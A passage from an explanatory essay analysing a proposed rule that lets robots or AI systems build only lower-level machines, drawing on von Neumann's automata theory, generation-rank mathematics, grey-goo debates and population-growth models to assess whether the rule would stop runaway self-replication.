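# Allowing robots to build only lower-level machines as a safeguard against runaway self-replication

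## The proposal and the danger it is meant to prevent

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself, and each copy can build further copies. Mathematicians and engineers have studied such machines since the 1940s. The fear that they might get out of control is older. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, lists writers who voiced it in every decade from the 1910s onwards. The worry is that machines multiplying without limit would take the materials, energy and land that people and other living things need.

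The lower-level rule is a proposed safeguard against that outcome. It allows a robot or an AI system to build only machines of a strictly lower level than its own, never copies or superiors. On a mining site, for example, a factory may build assembly robots and the assembly robots may build diggers, but the diggers build nothing. The factory may not build a second factory. A machine's level is its place in a stated ordering. Here machines are ranked by what they can build, but other versions of the rule could rank them by general ability or by permissions. Because each new machine has a lower level than its builder, and there is a lowest level, every chain of machines building machines eventually ends.

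### Self-replication and exponential growth

Freitas and Merkle call the simplest case unit replication. Each machine is an independent unit that draws on its surroundings to build an identical copy. The number of machines grows, they write, because both the original and the copy remain fertile.

The best-known illustration comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the general public to nanotechnology, manufacture with molecule-sized machinery. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler imagines a replicator of about a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second and so copies itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because each copy also builds copies, the population doubles every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or thirty-six doublings, there are more than 68 billion machines, whereas the first machine working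 alone would have made only thirty-six copies. By Drexler's figures, the machines would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two, if the chemicals that feed them had not run out long before.

If one act of building takes a time T, the population at time t is 2^(t/T) when every machine copies itself and 1 + t/T when only the first machine builds. How fast the machines build matters much less than whether their products can also build. A replicator ten times slower than Drexler's reaches 68 billion in a hundred hours instead of ten, while a single builder whose products cannot build would need about two million years at Drexler's original speed. The lower-level rule is meant to exploit this difference. Drexler's caveat about the chemicals means that exponential growth always stops eventually, so the danger is in what the machines use up before then.

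### Closure

Most machines that make things do not make copies of themselves. An assembly line makes cars, which cannot build more assembly lines, so it adds to the stock of goods but not to the number of producers. A machine that copies itself increases the number of producers, and so the rate at which everything else gets made.

Whether a production system can replicate itself depends on its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and instructions that it can supply for itself. A workshop that makes its own frames and gears but buys its microchips lacks full closure, and it cannot reproduce until somebody delivers the chips. Closure also depends on what the surroundings offer. Freitas and Merkle repeat an example from a NASA study, in which self-replication is very simple for a robot that only needs to push a fuse into another, similar robot to finish it. The difficult work was already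 done when the nearly finished robots were made.

A machine with poor closure may still belong to a larger system that reproduces. Samuel Butler argued in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that red clover has a reproductive system even though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. Similarly, a single machine tool can make only a small share of its own parts, but a collection of about a dozen different tools can make nearly all of theirs if people direct the cutting and assemble the pieces. Anyone who applies the lower-level rule therefore has to consider what machines can build together as well as alone.

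### Von Neumann's threshold

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in lectures in 1948 and 1949. The fullest version, given at the University of Illinois in December 1949, survives only in a faulty typescript that Arthur Burks edited heavily after von Neumann's death. In these lectures, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts: girders, muscles, organs that cut or fuse, and a few logical elements (*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, 1966). The automaton picks up parts and joins them according to a description in its memory.

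Von Neumann then asked whether such a machine can make anything as complicated as itself, meaning by "complication" how difficult and involved a thing's operations can be. He noticed that two opposite answers both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes, and a builder must contain a complete description of its product and rules for assembling it, so it seems that every product must be simpler than its builder. He called this tendency degenerative. Yet living organisms make others like themselves, and simple organisms have evolved into far more elaborate ones.

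His solution was to propose a critical size below which automata can produce only simpler ones. Above that size, they can produce their equals or superiors, and the process can become, in his word, "explosive". He guessed that this size was in the millions of elementary parts but said he had no good estimate, and he admitted that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it.

Von Neumann combined three devices to show that a machine can in principle get past the threshold. Device A is a general constructor that builds any machine X from a description of X, using up the description. Device B copies descriptions. Device C, the controller, has B make two copies of the description of X, has A build X from one of them, then attaches the other to X and releases the pair. When given a description of A + B + C, the three devices build a second set of themselves with its own description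 attached, and that set can repeat the process. The reasoning is not circular, because von Neumann defined all three devices for an arbitrary X before choosing A + B + C as X. If the description also includes another device D, the machine makes D along with each copy of itself.

In this design, the same hardware builds a simple product or a copy of itself, depending on the description it receives. A constructor that held plans for diggers but not for constructors would therefore follow the lower-level rule, even though its hardware would be just as capable of building constructors. Von Neumann also remarked that A, B and C can reproduce themselves only in combination, so an inspector who examined the three devices separately would find no replicator.

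Von Neumann regarded degeneration as a limit to overcome. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work on self-reproducing machines, he wanted automata complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and he valued self-reproduction and evolution as means to that end. The lower-level rule instead imposes degeneration on machines that are above the threshold and could build their equals.

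A machine can make another as good as itself, so the lower-level rule has to be enforced by leaving out parts, withholding plans, or having people and programs check what a machine is about to build. Freitas and Merkle describe an old claim of "necessary degeneracy", which holds that a machine can never make its equal and would make the rule superfluous if it were true. They answer it with the fertilised human egg, a single cell that builds a body of trillions of cells.

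### From Dyson's warning to grey goo

Freitas and Merkle name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to warn of the danger. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, a reprinted lecture from 1972, Dyson (2002) expected people to learn within the next century to build an "egg machine" whose progeny would grow into an industrial complex of any size. He thought that wise use of the technology could remove the purely economic troubles of rich and poor nations alike, but that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Dyson assumed that the machines' programs would always stay under human control, so the disaster he warned of did not depend on people losing that control. He suggested that people might strictly limit self-reproducing machines on Earth and leave the collection of minerals from the sea to corals and oysters. He thought the machines belonged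 on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they could run on rock and sunlight at no risk to the Earth's ecology.

In 1986, Drexler gave the popular name "grey goo" to the scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the environment as they multiply. Freitas and Merkle quote his warning that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. They prefer the more exact term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's living matter.

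In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper on molecular manufacturing. The announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), reported the paper's main point as an admission that large-scale manufacture of this kind does not need self-replicating machines. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that he would have chosen a less catchy term than "grey goo" if he could turn the clock back. He now called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" because systems that do not replicate are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would take. He still stated that physical law does not forbid such a replicator, but his chief worry had moved to what people would deliberately do with powerful technology in a world of economic and strategic competition. That is a serious point against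 treating the lower-level rule as a complete safety policy, because a rule against accidental multiplication does little about people who are willing to break it to get a dangerous machine.

The Foresight Institute's blog post *self replicating machines and risk* makes a similar objection using two imaginary machines. Machine 1 can make machine 2 but cannot copy itself, while machine 2 can copy itself but cannot make machine 1. The post argues that a government seeking a complete nanotechnology industry would gain more from machine 1, and that self-replication is therefore worthless as a test of risk. This is a stronger objection to tests that consider only whether a given machine can copy itself than to the lower-level rule, which also applies to the machines it builds and so would prohibit machine 2 from copying itself. But the example shows that a machine can be dangerous because of what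 it can make, even if it never copies itself.

### The nearest statements of the rule

The lower-level rule has no known founding text. Anyone assessing it has to piece it together from the theory of self-reproducing machines, the engineering literature on safe replicators and recent AI policy. The two closest statements are informal, and neither has quite the same purpose as the rule.

One version of the proposal appears in *An Implication of the Zeroth Law of Robotics*, an undated journal entry on the technology site Slashdot by the pseudonymous author Morosoph. It starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid robots to harm people or humanity. Morosoph expects that people will build war robots without these laws, and proposes that such robots should not reproduce. Any robot that such a robot builds "must have a lower complexity than itself, and carry the same condition." Carrying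 the same condition extends the restriction to later generations, which a rule about whole lines of descent needs. Morosoph is worried about natural selection rather than the number of robots, because copying errors that favour a robot's own survival would spread and slowly make robots selfish. Robots that obey Asimov's laws could still reproduce, so Morosoph's version would not limit their growth.

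The other is a post on the forum LessWrong, *keeping self replicating nanobots in check*, which applies the idea to building instructions. A nanobot in this scheme never copies its own instructions. It downloads them from a "master" nanobot, which stores them in a different format and gets its own copy from a larger machine one level up, and so on. No set of instructions can produce another set at its own level, and a corrupted set cannot sustain itself. One commenter objected that the scheme only moves the problem up a level, to runaway or corrupted controllers. The post's author answered that the top machines would be few and large, and so easier to control or destroy. After another reader pointed to error-correcting codes, however, the author concluded that the hierarchy was probably unnecessary. The scheme would restrict only the copying of instructions, so the machines could keep multiplying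 for as long as the masters supplied them with instructions.

Related ideas appear in more formal work. Generation theory, a mathematical treatment of machines that build machines, ranks a machine by how many further generations it can start. Freitas and Merkle recommend keeping replicators inside controlled factories, where they would make simpler products for use outside. Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, would cap the number of replication cycles, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. In AI policy, scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 set a red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The factory proposal, the cap and the Beijing red line all permit some self-replication under conditions, whereas the lower-level rule permits none.

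### The argument in steps

The case for the rule as a protection against grey goo has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A population of machines can grow without limit only if some machines have descendants that can build at their ancestor's level.
2. The lower-level rule forbids machines to build such descendants.
3. So, where every machine keeps the rule, the growth of the population is limited.
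4. So the machines leave people the resources they need.

Whether the rule limits growth can be checked mathematically, but the answer depends largely on what "limited" means. A factory that never wears out could keep building diggers forever without breaking the rule, though the number of diggers would grow at a steady rate instead of doubling repeatedly.

The claim that limiting replication would spare resources is about the physical world, and it can be false even if the rule does limit replication. A digger that builds no other machines can still strip a hillside. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, each automatic factory keeps to its own territory, yet the network has used up half a dozen basic minerals. Machines can also replicate without depleting the resources we want to protect, since Dyson's machines on the asteroids could multiply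 for a very long time without taking anything from the Earth. Evidence that the rule limits replication is therefore not evidence that it spares resources, and each claim needs its own test. Both claims also depend on an ordering of machines that gives "lower" a definite meaning, and von Neumann could not supply such an ordering for complication.

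## What counts as a lower-level machine

The lower-level rule needs a way to rank machines, and von Neumann's idea of complication was too vague to provide one. In *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, University of Michigan engineers Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) ranked machines by the descendants they can have, which are easier to count. Their generation theory covers anything that can produce another thing of its kind, including robots, bacteria and pieces of code.

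Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, used the theory to look for robots whose lines of descent never end. They wanted to found a robot colony in space from the smallest possible cargo, since every kilogram of payload requires launching about eighty more. Anyone enforcing the lower-level rule would look for the same robots in order to exclude them.

### Generation rank

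Menezes and Kabamba define a generation system as (U, M, R, G). M is the set of machines and R is the set of resources they can work on. The generation function G gives the outcome, G(x, r), when machine x works on resource r. U contains the machines, the resources and all the outcomes, some of which are neither machines nor resources. If G(x, r) is a machine y, then x can build y, and if y is x itself, then x can replicate. Machines of identical design count as one member of M, so M is in effect a list of machine types.

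The theory sorts machines into nested sets. The first set, M0, contains all the machines, and each later set contains the machines that can build a member of the set before it. Suppose that a factory F can build an assembler A, that A can build a digger D, and that D can build nothing. Then M0 contains all three, M1 contains F and A, M2 contains only F, and M3 is empty because nothing can build F. M∞ contains the machines that belong to every one of these sets.

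The generation rank of a machine outside M∞ is the index of the last set the machine belongs to. F has rank 2, A has rank 1 and D has rank 0. The rank is also the number of further generations in the longest line the machine can start.

A machine outside M∞ can build only machines of lower rank. Suppose a machine of rank 3 builds a machine y. If y belonged to M3, its builder would belong to M4 and would not have rank 3. So y has rank 2 or less, and the same reasoning works for every other rank. The machine's descendants can never enter M∞ either, because any machine that could build a member of M∞ would itself belong to M∞. For this reason, Kabamba and colleagues describe building as degenerative "in most cases".

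Machines in M∞ can avoid degeneration. The rank of the whole system is the number at which the sets stop shrinking, and every machine in M∞ has that same rank. Kabamba and colleagues proved that a machine can avoid degeneration if and only if its rank reaches this number, called the von Neumann rank threshold. In the mining example, the sets stop shrinking at M3, so the threshold is 3, and no machine reaches it. The threshold is a number of generations, rather than the critical number of parts that von Neumann had guessed at, and it holds only for a particular list of machines and resources.

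### When levels can exist

The rule works if every type of machine has a number and each builder's number is higher than its product's. The build graph has an arrow from each type to every type it can build. A finite list of types can be numbered this way exactly when its build graph has no build cycle, which is a path of arrows that returns to its starting type.

If there is a cycle, the numbers would have to fall at every step and still return to their starting value, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, a path never visits the same type twice, so with n types no path has more than n − 1 steps. We can then give each type a generation rank equal to the length of the longest path that starts from it. Whenever x can build y, x's longest path is at least one step longer than y's, so x gets the higher rank.

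Checking whether M∞ is empty gives the same answer. A machine in M∞ can start a path of n steps, which visits n + 1 types, counting repeats. The list has only n types, so the path repeats at least one and contains a cycle. Conversely, any machine on a cycle, or with a path leading into one, can start a path of any length and so belongs to M∞.

Menezes and Kabamba record the build graph in a table of ones and zeros called the descendancy matrix, N. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if type i can build type j. The entries of N^k count the k-step paths between types. The graph has no cycle exactly when some power of N contains only zeros, and with n types it is enough to check powers up to N^n.

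The test can also be done by hand. A machine that builds nothing has a row of zeros. We delete that row and the matching column. Any machine that could build only the deleted machine now has a row of zeros too, so we delete it next. If the deletions eventually empty the table, levels exist; otherwise, the remaining machines are M∞.

In the mining example, N³ contains only zeros. If the diggers gained the tools and parts to build assemblers, assemblers and diggers could build each other. N³ would then equal N, so no power of N would be zero.

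| | D builds nothing | D can also build A |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | F, A | F, A, D |
| M2 | F | F, A, D |
| M3 | empty | F, A, D |
| M∞ | empty | F, A, D |
| Rank of the system | 3 | 0 |
| Ranks of F, A and D | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

All three machines now belong to M∞, although nothing can build another factory (F) if the first breaks down. The other two types can continue from a single assembler. M∞ contains every machine that can start an endless line of descendants, including machines whose own type never reappears in that line.

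The ranks in the last row are misleading. The digger had rank 0 when it could build nothing, and it still has rank 0 now that it can start an endless line. This is because the sets stop shrinking immediately, and the machines in M∞ take the system's rank. Menezes and Kabamba write in one of their proofs that adding machines or resources to a family, a system in which any two machines share an ancestor, never lowers its rank. But this example is a family, and the addition lowers its rank from 3 to 0. An inspector should therefore check whether a machine belongs to M∞ before relying on its rank.

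To restore the levels, somebody has to remove one of the two arrows between A and D. The theory can be used to find the cycle, but people have to decide which product they can do without. If diggers stop building assemblers, the levels 2, 1 and 0 return. If assemblers stop building diggers, F and D are both at level 1 and A is at level 0, but no machine on the site can make a digger.

The calculation is easy, but filling in the table correctly is harder. Menezes and Kabamba apply their method to a replicating robot that Suthakorn, Kwon and Chirikjian built from LEGO Mindstorms kits. They list nine machine types, counting any two or more kit components fixed together as a machine. In their list of building steps, the robot with a gripper produces the plain prototype, but their 81-entry table wrongly has a zero for that step. With the zero, only the prototype is in M∞, the set of machines that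 can start an endless line, and the threshold is 3. Changing the zero to a one adds the robot with the gripper to M∞ and lowers the threshold to 2.

The no-cycle test also depends on the list of types being finite. If every machine builds a successor with one more unit of memory than itself, no type recurs, so there is no cycle, but the line never ends. In general, there may be no way to predict whether a line of new types will end. Each machine could carry out one step of a computation and pass the result to its successor, so that the line stops only if the computation does, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a computation will stop. For machines that can design new types, the rule therefore has to fix a finite set of levels beforehand and assign every new design to one of them before it is built.

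### Cycles through several types

Forbidding robots to build their own type would not be enough to prevent runaway replication. If type A can build only type B, and type B can build only type A, every robot obeys that rule, but each type can still reproduce through the other and multiply without limit. The lower-level rule forbids this arrangement because A would have to be above B and B above A.

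In the descendancy matrix N, a ban on robots building their own type restricts only the diagonal, where each type's row meets its own column. The cycle between A and B appears on the diagonal of N², and a cycle of three types appears on the diagonal of N³. Extending the ban to grandchildren would still allow the cycle of three, and a ban covering any fixed number of generations would still allow longer cycles. The rule therefore needs an ordering of all the types.

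The programmer Kragen Sitaker proposed the same arrangement as a safety measure in *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (2016), where he calls it alternation of generations. He argues that robots of either type could produce any quantity of the other type without making exponential growth possible, because such growth needs both construction programs and all the raw materials at once. This is correct as long as somebody keeps the two sets of programs and materials apart. If the site has only the program and materials for B, A can build B but B can't build A, so the build graph has no cycle.

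But each change of supplies multiplies the population. If every robot builds ten of the other type before the supplies change, one A leads to ten Bs, then a hundred As, then a thousand Bs. Sitaker's safeguard therefore depends on the people who control the supplies, whereas under the lower-level rule the Bs could not build As.

Engineers have good reasons to want such cycles. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian, in *Towards cyclic fabrication systems for modular robotics and rapid manufacturing*, define a cyclic fabrication system as a network of materials, tools and processes that can produce all or most of its own components. In an example Sitaker takes from them, a wax mould shapes polyurethane resin into a hard tool that can cut new wax moulds, so neither tool makes its own type. Hall (1999), in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, describes a longer,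 industrial-scale cycle in which some factories build parts, others assemble them into robots, and the robots close the cycle. The lower-level rule would require breaking each of these cycles somewhere, and people would have to make the missing tool or machine themselves.

### How supplies change a machine's level

An arrow in the build graph means that a machine can build a product from some resource in R. The same machine can therefore have different levels in places with different resources. An assembler with steel and wire may be able to build only diggers. If it also finds a crate of finished controllers, it may be able to build assemblers, which would put it in M∞. An assembler that has to start from ore may be unable to build anything.

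In the extreme case, a machine's level depends entirely on what it is supplied with. For example, we can't assign a level to von Neumann's general constructor until we know which descriptions and parts it will receive.

More resources can add arrows to the build graph but never remove any, so levels that are valid on one site may be impossible on a richer one. A cautious regulator would assign levels based on the richest supplies a machine might find, because those levels will hold everywhere else. Menezes and Kabamba's assumption that every resource is inexhaustible is also cautious, since in practice replication around a cycle in the graph may stop when the controllers run out.

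Resources may also include other machines. In *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, Gitik (2018) allows what she calls cannibalization, the use of machines that have finished their work as parts or materials for new ones. A digger that can take the controller out of a broken assembler has a source of controllers that isn't on any delivery list. A regulator would therefore have to count the machines on a site, including broken ones, as resources.

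It can also be unclear whether a machine has built something or only finished it. Gitik excludes trivial cases by requiring that a machine never be among the resources used to generate it. But the last step in Menezes and Kabamba's account of the LEGO system starts with a complete robot hanging on its assembly hooks and ends with a free one. The step satisfies the condition only because "prototype robot on hooks" and "prototype robot" are separate entries in the list of machines. A manufacturer could similarly list a factory's nearly finished copy of itself as a separate product and present its completion as a minor adjustment. The rule therefore needs a definition of building that includes final assembly and activation.

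Better equipment can raise a machine's level too. Kabamba and colleagues simulated a robot arm assembling another arm from its components. Small positioning errors grew from one generation to the next until an arm could no longer build a working successor. When the researchers added sensors and feedback control to correct the errors, the arms could keep reproducing. The calculated thresholds agreed with the simulation in both cases. A machine that seems safely below the threshold because it is imprecise may cross it after an upgrade.

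Watching a machine work does not establish its level either. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) deals with patterns on a grid of cells, where a fixed rule determines how each cell changes. According to the paper, an adequate definition of self-reproduction must account for the information that the grid's rule supplies, and a record of what happened is not enough to distinguish construction from copying. The difference lies in what would have happened under other conditions. Likewise, an assembler may have built only diggers for years because nobody gave it anything else to build.

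### Machines that build together

So far each product has had a single builder, but several robots may have to work together to produce a new one. Gitik therefore changed the generation function to take a set of machines and a set of resources and return a set of machines. By her definition, a set of machines is self-replicating if it can generate itself from some set of resources, even if none of its members could do so alone.

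Two machines at the lowest level can sometimes build a higher-level machine together. Suppose a factory can build a lifter and a welder, neither of which can build anything alone. The factory seems to be at level 1 and the other two at level 0. But if the lifter holds the girders while the welder joins them, the pair can build a second factory. A build graph that shows only what each machine can build alone would leave this out.

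Natural systems often work in this way. In Menezes and Kabamba's model of a new aquarium, algae produce the oxygen that bacteria need to multiply. The bacteria release carbon dioxide from waste, and the algae need that carbon dioxide to multiply.

Gitik's own graph has a point for every possible set of machines rather than one for each machine. It covers cases like the lifter and welder, but it grows quickly. Ten types of machine form 1,024 sets, and thirty form more than a billion.

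There are two ways to extend the lower-level rule to teams. The strict version requires a product to be at a lower level than every machine that helps build it. An inspector can then draw an arrow from each helper to the product and look for cycles as before, without listing all the sets. In the example, the arrows from the lifter and the welder to the factory would reveal the cycle. But the strict version forbids too much. If digging the ore counts as helping, a digger at level 0 could not supply a factory that builds assemblers at level 1.

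The looser version requires a product to be lower than the highest machine in the team. The digger may then supply ore to the factory for building an assembler, because the factory is above the assembler. The lifter and the welder may not build a factory, because neither of them is above it. Some lines of descent can continue indefinitely, as diggers supply ore for new assemblers and the assemblers build new diggers. But every new assembler needs a factory, and no team can build another factory. This version is safe only if the higher machine is really necessary. If the lifter and the welder could do the whole job while an existing factory stood idle, they would have the ability that the rule is meant to exclude.

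### Three meanings of "level"

Generation rank orders machines by what they can build, but the rule could also use general ability or permissions. If machines obey the rule and there are finitely many levels, every line in which each machine has a single builder will end under any of the three orderings, since the proof depends only on the level numbers. But if general ability is a score that can take any value, there are infinitely many levels, and the score could fall from 100 to 99, then 98.5, then 98.25 and so on forever without reaching 98. A rule based on such scores has to require a minimum drop in each generation.

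The orderings disagree about particular machines:

| Machine | What it can build | General ability | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever design program with no tools | Nothing | High | Few |
| Penrose plywood assembly | Copies of itself, from loose pieces | None | None |
| Locked copy of an assembler | The same as the original, if the lock fails | The same as the original | Fewer than the original |

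Suppose an assembler with little general ability could make a computer running the design program. The rule allows this if level means what a machine can build, since the program builds nothing and ranks at the bottom, but forbids it if level means general ability, since the program then ranks far above the assembler. The program does not add to the number of machines that build, but it may produce blueprints, a resource that can let other machines build more than before. A machine of rank 0 can therefore create a build cycle among its neighbours without building anything itself.

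The plywood assemblies are the reverse case. Sipper's *Go Forth* describes how the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, the physicist, made small pieces of plywood that showed a simple form of self-replication. The pieces had no intelligence, so a test of general ability would put them at the bottom of the scale, and an inspector who looked only for clever machines would pass them as harmless.

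Even "what it can build" is ambiguous, because it could mean the range of a machine's products or the length of the line of descendants it can start. Langton's *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* concludes that a machine that can construct anything can reproduce itself, but that a machine can also reproduce itself without being able to construct anything else of note. Langton demonstrated this with a simple structure that stores its description in a loop. Ranking machines by their range of products would put this structure below a workshop that makes a thousand kinds of tool but no workshops. The lower-level rule depends instead on the length of the line, which puts the structure in M∞ but not necessarily the workshop.

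Complexity, the measure in Morosoph's version of the rule, is also an imperfect substitute. Kabamba and colleagues derived the minimum description length a machine needs to keep its descendants from degenerating. For the same list of machines and resources, a machine with a shorter description is safely below the threshold. But a machine with a longer description may still be unable to build anything, as the design program shows.

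Permissions are the easiest of the three to check because somebody assigns them, whereas the general ability of an AI system is difficult to measure. But a machine's hardware may be able to do more than its permissions allow. For example, an assembler could build an exact physical copy of itself with a lock that prevents the copy from building anything. The copy would be at a lower level by permissions, even though its hardware is just as capable of building, and if the lock failed, the assembler would have replicated. Ranking machines by physical building ability would forbid the assembler from making this copy.

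The rule also needs a single ordering of machines. Suppose it allows any product that is lower than its builder in either ability or permissions. A clever robot with few permissions may then build a dull robot with many, because the product is less able. The dull robot may in turn build another robot of the clever type, because that product has fewer permissions, so the two types form a build cycle. Requiring products to be lower in both respects would prevent this, but it would also forbid many harmless products.

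Of the three orderings, the one based on what a machine can build best fits the goal of preventing runaway replication. An ordering by general ability would do more to stop machines from building machines more intelligent than themselves, which is a different danger. It would also stop a simple factory from making an advanced computer, even if the computer could never build anything.

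## How the rule changes population growth

The lower-level rule limits the length of each line of descent but not the number of lines. Showing that it stops runaway growth therefore requires a proof that every line ends and a separate calculation of how many machines the lines can produce.

### Every line of descent ends

If the levels are numbered in whole numbers from 0 upwards, a machine at level k can build only machines at level k − 1 or lower, those machines can build only machines at level k − 2 or lower, and so on. Machines at level 0 build nothing, so a line of descent that starts at level k ends after at most k steps and contains at most k + 1 machines.

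The proof relies only on the fact that whole numbers cannot keep falling without going below zero. It holds however fast, clever or durable the machines are, as long as someone has assigned their levels correctly for the site where they work. When a team builds a machine under the looser version of the rule, the machine's level is lower than that of the team's highest-level member, so levels fall along the line of descent through those members.

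The rule alone does not limit the number of machines, since a factory that never wears out can go on building diggers forever. The total is finite only if every machine stops after a finite number of products. A machine at level 0 then adds only itself to the total, a machine at level 1 adds itself and finitely many products, and the same reasoning applies to each higher level. Even so, nobody can state the total beforehand without knowing the largest number of products a machine may build.

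### A simple model

To compare growth with and without the rule, suppose that machines never wear out or run short of anything, and that each one builds r products a month on average, starting as soon as it is finished. Real machine populations would grow more slowly than in this simple model.

If every machine builds r copies of itself a month, the number of machines, N, grows at the rate dN/dt = rN. A population that starts with one machine reaches N = e^(rt) after t months, where e is about 2.718.

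Now suppose that the rule applies, that a single top machine has k levels below it, and that each machine builds only at the level just below its own. Let N_j be the number of machines j levels below the top. The top machine builds r products a month, so N_1 = rt. Those machines together build r × rt products a month, and adding these up over time gives N_2 = (rt)²/2. In general, dN_j/dt = rN_(j−1), which gives N_j = (rt)^j / j!, where j! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to j. The total is

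N(t) = 1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^k/k!

The full exponential e^(rt) is the same series continued forever. Each term is the size of one generation, and a freely replicating population also has (rt)^j / j! machines in generation j. The rule leaves the first k generations unchanged and removes all later ones. Lineages that skip a level reach the bottom sooner, so the formula gives the largest population the rule allows at this building rate.

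Freitas and Merkle get the same series by imagining a replicator that puts each part of its copy to work as soon as it is finished, instead of waiting for the whole. If the copy comes in two halves, one replication cycle yields 2.25 machines instead of 2. Three parts give 2.37, four give 2.44, and as the parts get smaller, the total approaches 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + … = e. They compare this to compound interest. By the same comparison, a rule with one level below the top gives simple interest, because only the original capital earns interest.

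With r = 1, the model gives these totals:

| Time | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 20 | Free replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 months | 13 | 373 | about 161,000 | about 163,000 |
| 60 months | 61 | 37,861 | about 2 × 10^17 | about 10^26 |

With three levels below the top, growth is polynomial, and in the long run the number of machines rises with the cube of time. After 60 months, 36,000 of the 37,861 machines are at the bottom level and build nothing. The population then takes about sixteen months to double, and each later doubling takes longer. A freely replicating population doubles every three weeks for as long as its supplies last.

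With twenty levels, however, the total after a year is within about 1% of free replication. In a freely replicating population, the average machine is rt generations from the original, so after 12 months most machines are near the twelfth generation and few are beyond the twentieth. The rule has little effect until rt exceeds k. Even when the two are equal, at 12 levels and 12 months, the population is 58% of what free replication would give.

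Drexler's thousand-second replicator shows how much the number of levels matters for fast machines. His machines work in step, each finishing one copy per cycle, so the count differs slightly from the continuous model. A machine in generation j is the last in a chain of j copies, each made in a different cycle, and every choice of j cycles gives one such machine. After n cycles, generation j therefore contains "n choose j" machines, an entry in a row of Pascal's triangle. In the 36 cycles that take free replication to 68 billion machines, three levels below the top would allow 1 + 36 + 630 + 7,140 = 7,807, but twenty levels would allow about 55 billion.

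A regulator therefore has to consider building speed when choosing the number of levels. Drexler's machines could complete twenty levels in under six hours, whereas factories that take six months to build would need ten years.

These figures for the continuous model are averages. If the machines finish their products at random moments, free replication is a Yule process, in which the number of descendants of one individual follows a geometric distribution, as *Another view of sequential sampling in the birth process with immigration* (2022) explains. For an average of 163,000 machines, about one population in ten would have fewer than 17,000 and about one in ten would have more than 375,000. An inspector who found a small population after a year could not conclude from its size that the machines were obeying the rule.

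### Limits on products and working life

The model's top machine goes on building forever, so the total has no upper limit. A second restriction can supply one. If each machine may build at most b products, there are at most b machines one level below the top, b² two levels below and so on. The number of machines ever built, including the top one, cannot exceed

1 + b + b² + … + b^k = (b^(k+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

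For b = 10 and k = 6, this gives 1,111,111, of which a million are at the bottom level.

*Re-inventing Willis*, a history of how scientists in many fields rediscovered the mathematics of branching descent, describes two physical processes that show how fixing the number of generations limits growth. In a mass of uranium, a neutron can split a nucleus and release two or three more neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. If enough of them hit nuclei before escaping, the uranium explodes. In an electron multiplier, each electron that strikes a target can release up to ten more, which go on to the next target, but the device has a fixed number of targets. Six targets would turn one electron into as many as a million, and the process would then stop. The output depends on how many targets the designer installed, much as the number of machines depends on the number of levels.

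Wear also limits the population. Suppose that people keep the top machine in repair permanently, while every other machine has an average working life of T months. The first level below the top gains r machines a month and loses N_1/T, so it settles at rT machines. The next level settles at (rT)², and the steady total is

1 + rT + (rT)² + … + (rT)^k

With one product a month, a working life of 12 months and three levels below the top, the population settles at 1,885 machines. In the model, it reaches about 185 after one year and 1,660 after five. Once the population has settled, the machines keep using materials because they build about 157 replacements a month.

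Wear does much less to slow free replication. Freitas and Merkle give the growth rate as R = b − m, where b is the birth rate rather than a maximum number of products, and m is the death rate. The population grows exponentially whenever R is positive. With the same figures, R is 1 − 1/12 a month, and the population after five years is still about 8 × 10^23.

Even without a rule about levels, every line of self-copying machines would eventually die out if machines wore out so quickly that each built fewer than one working copy on average. But this safeguard is sensitive to small changes in that average. At 0.9 copies per machine, a line contains ten machines in total on average, while at 1.1, some lines may never end. Under the lower-level rule with three levels, the same change would raise the steady total from about 3.4 machines to 4.6.

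The steady total is more sensitive to working life when machines are durable. Doubling the working life, T, from 12 months to 24 raises the total from 1,885 to 14,425, because its largest term contains the cube of T. Repair could therefore undo much of the benefit of wear. If diggers and assemblers may repair machines of their own level indefinitely, the rule still holds, because no machine builds an equal, but the population no longer settles. A rule-maker who relies on wear has to restrict repair as well as building.

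People can also speed up growth by ordering more machines. The rule prevents a top machine from building another, but people may build as many as they like. If they add one a month, they act as one more level, and the population in the model grows with the fourth power of time instead of the cube. If they order more top machines as the population grows, growth can become exponential again. Suppose that machines do not wear out, that there are three levels below the top, and that people order one top machine a month for every thousand machines already at work. The population then doubles about every four months, even though every machine obeys the rule. When people stop placing orders, growth becomes polynomial again.

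### Studies of limited replication

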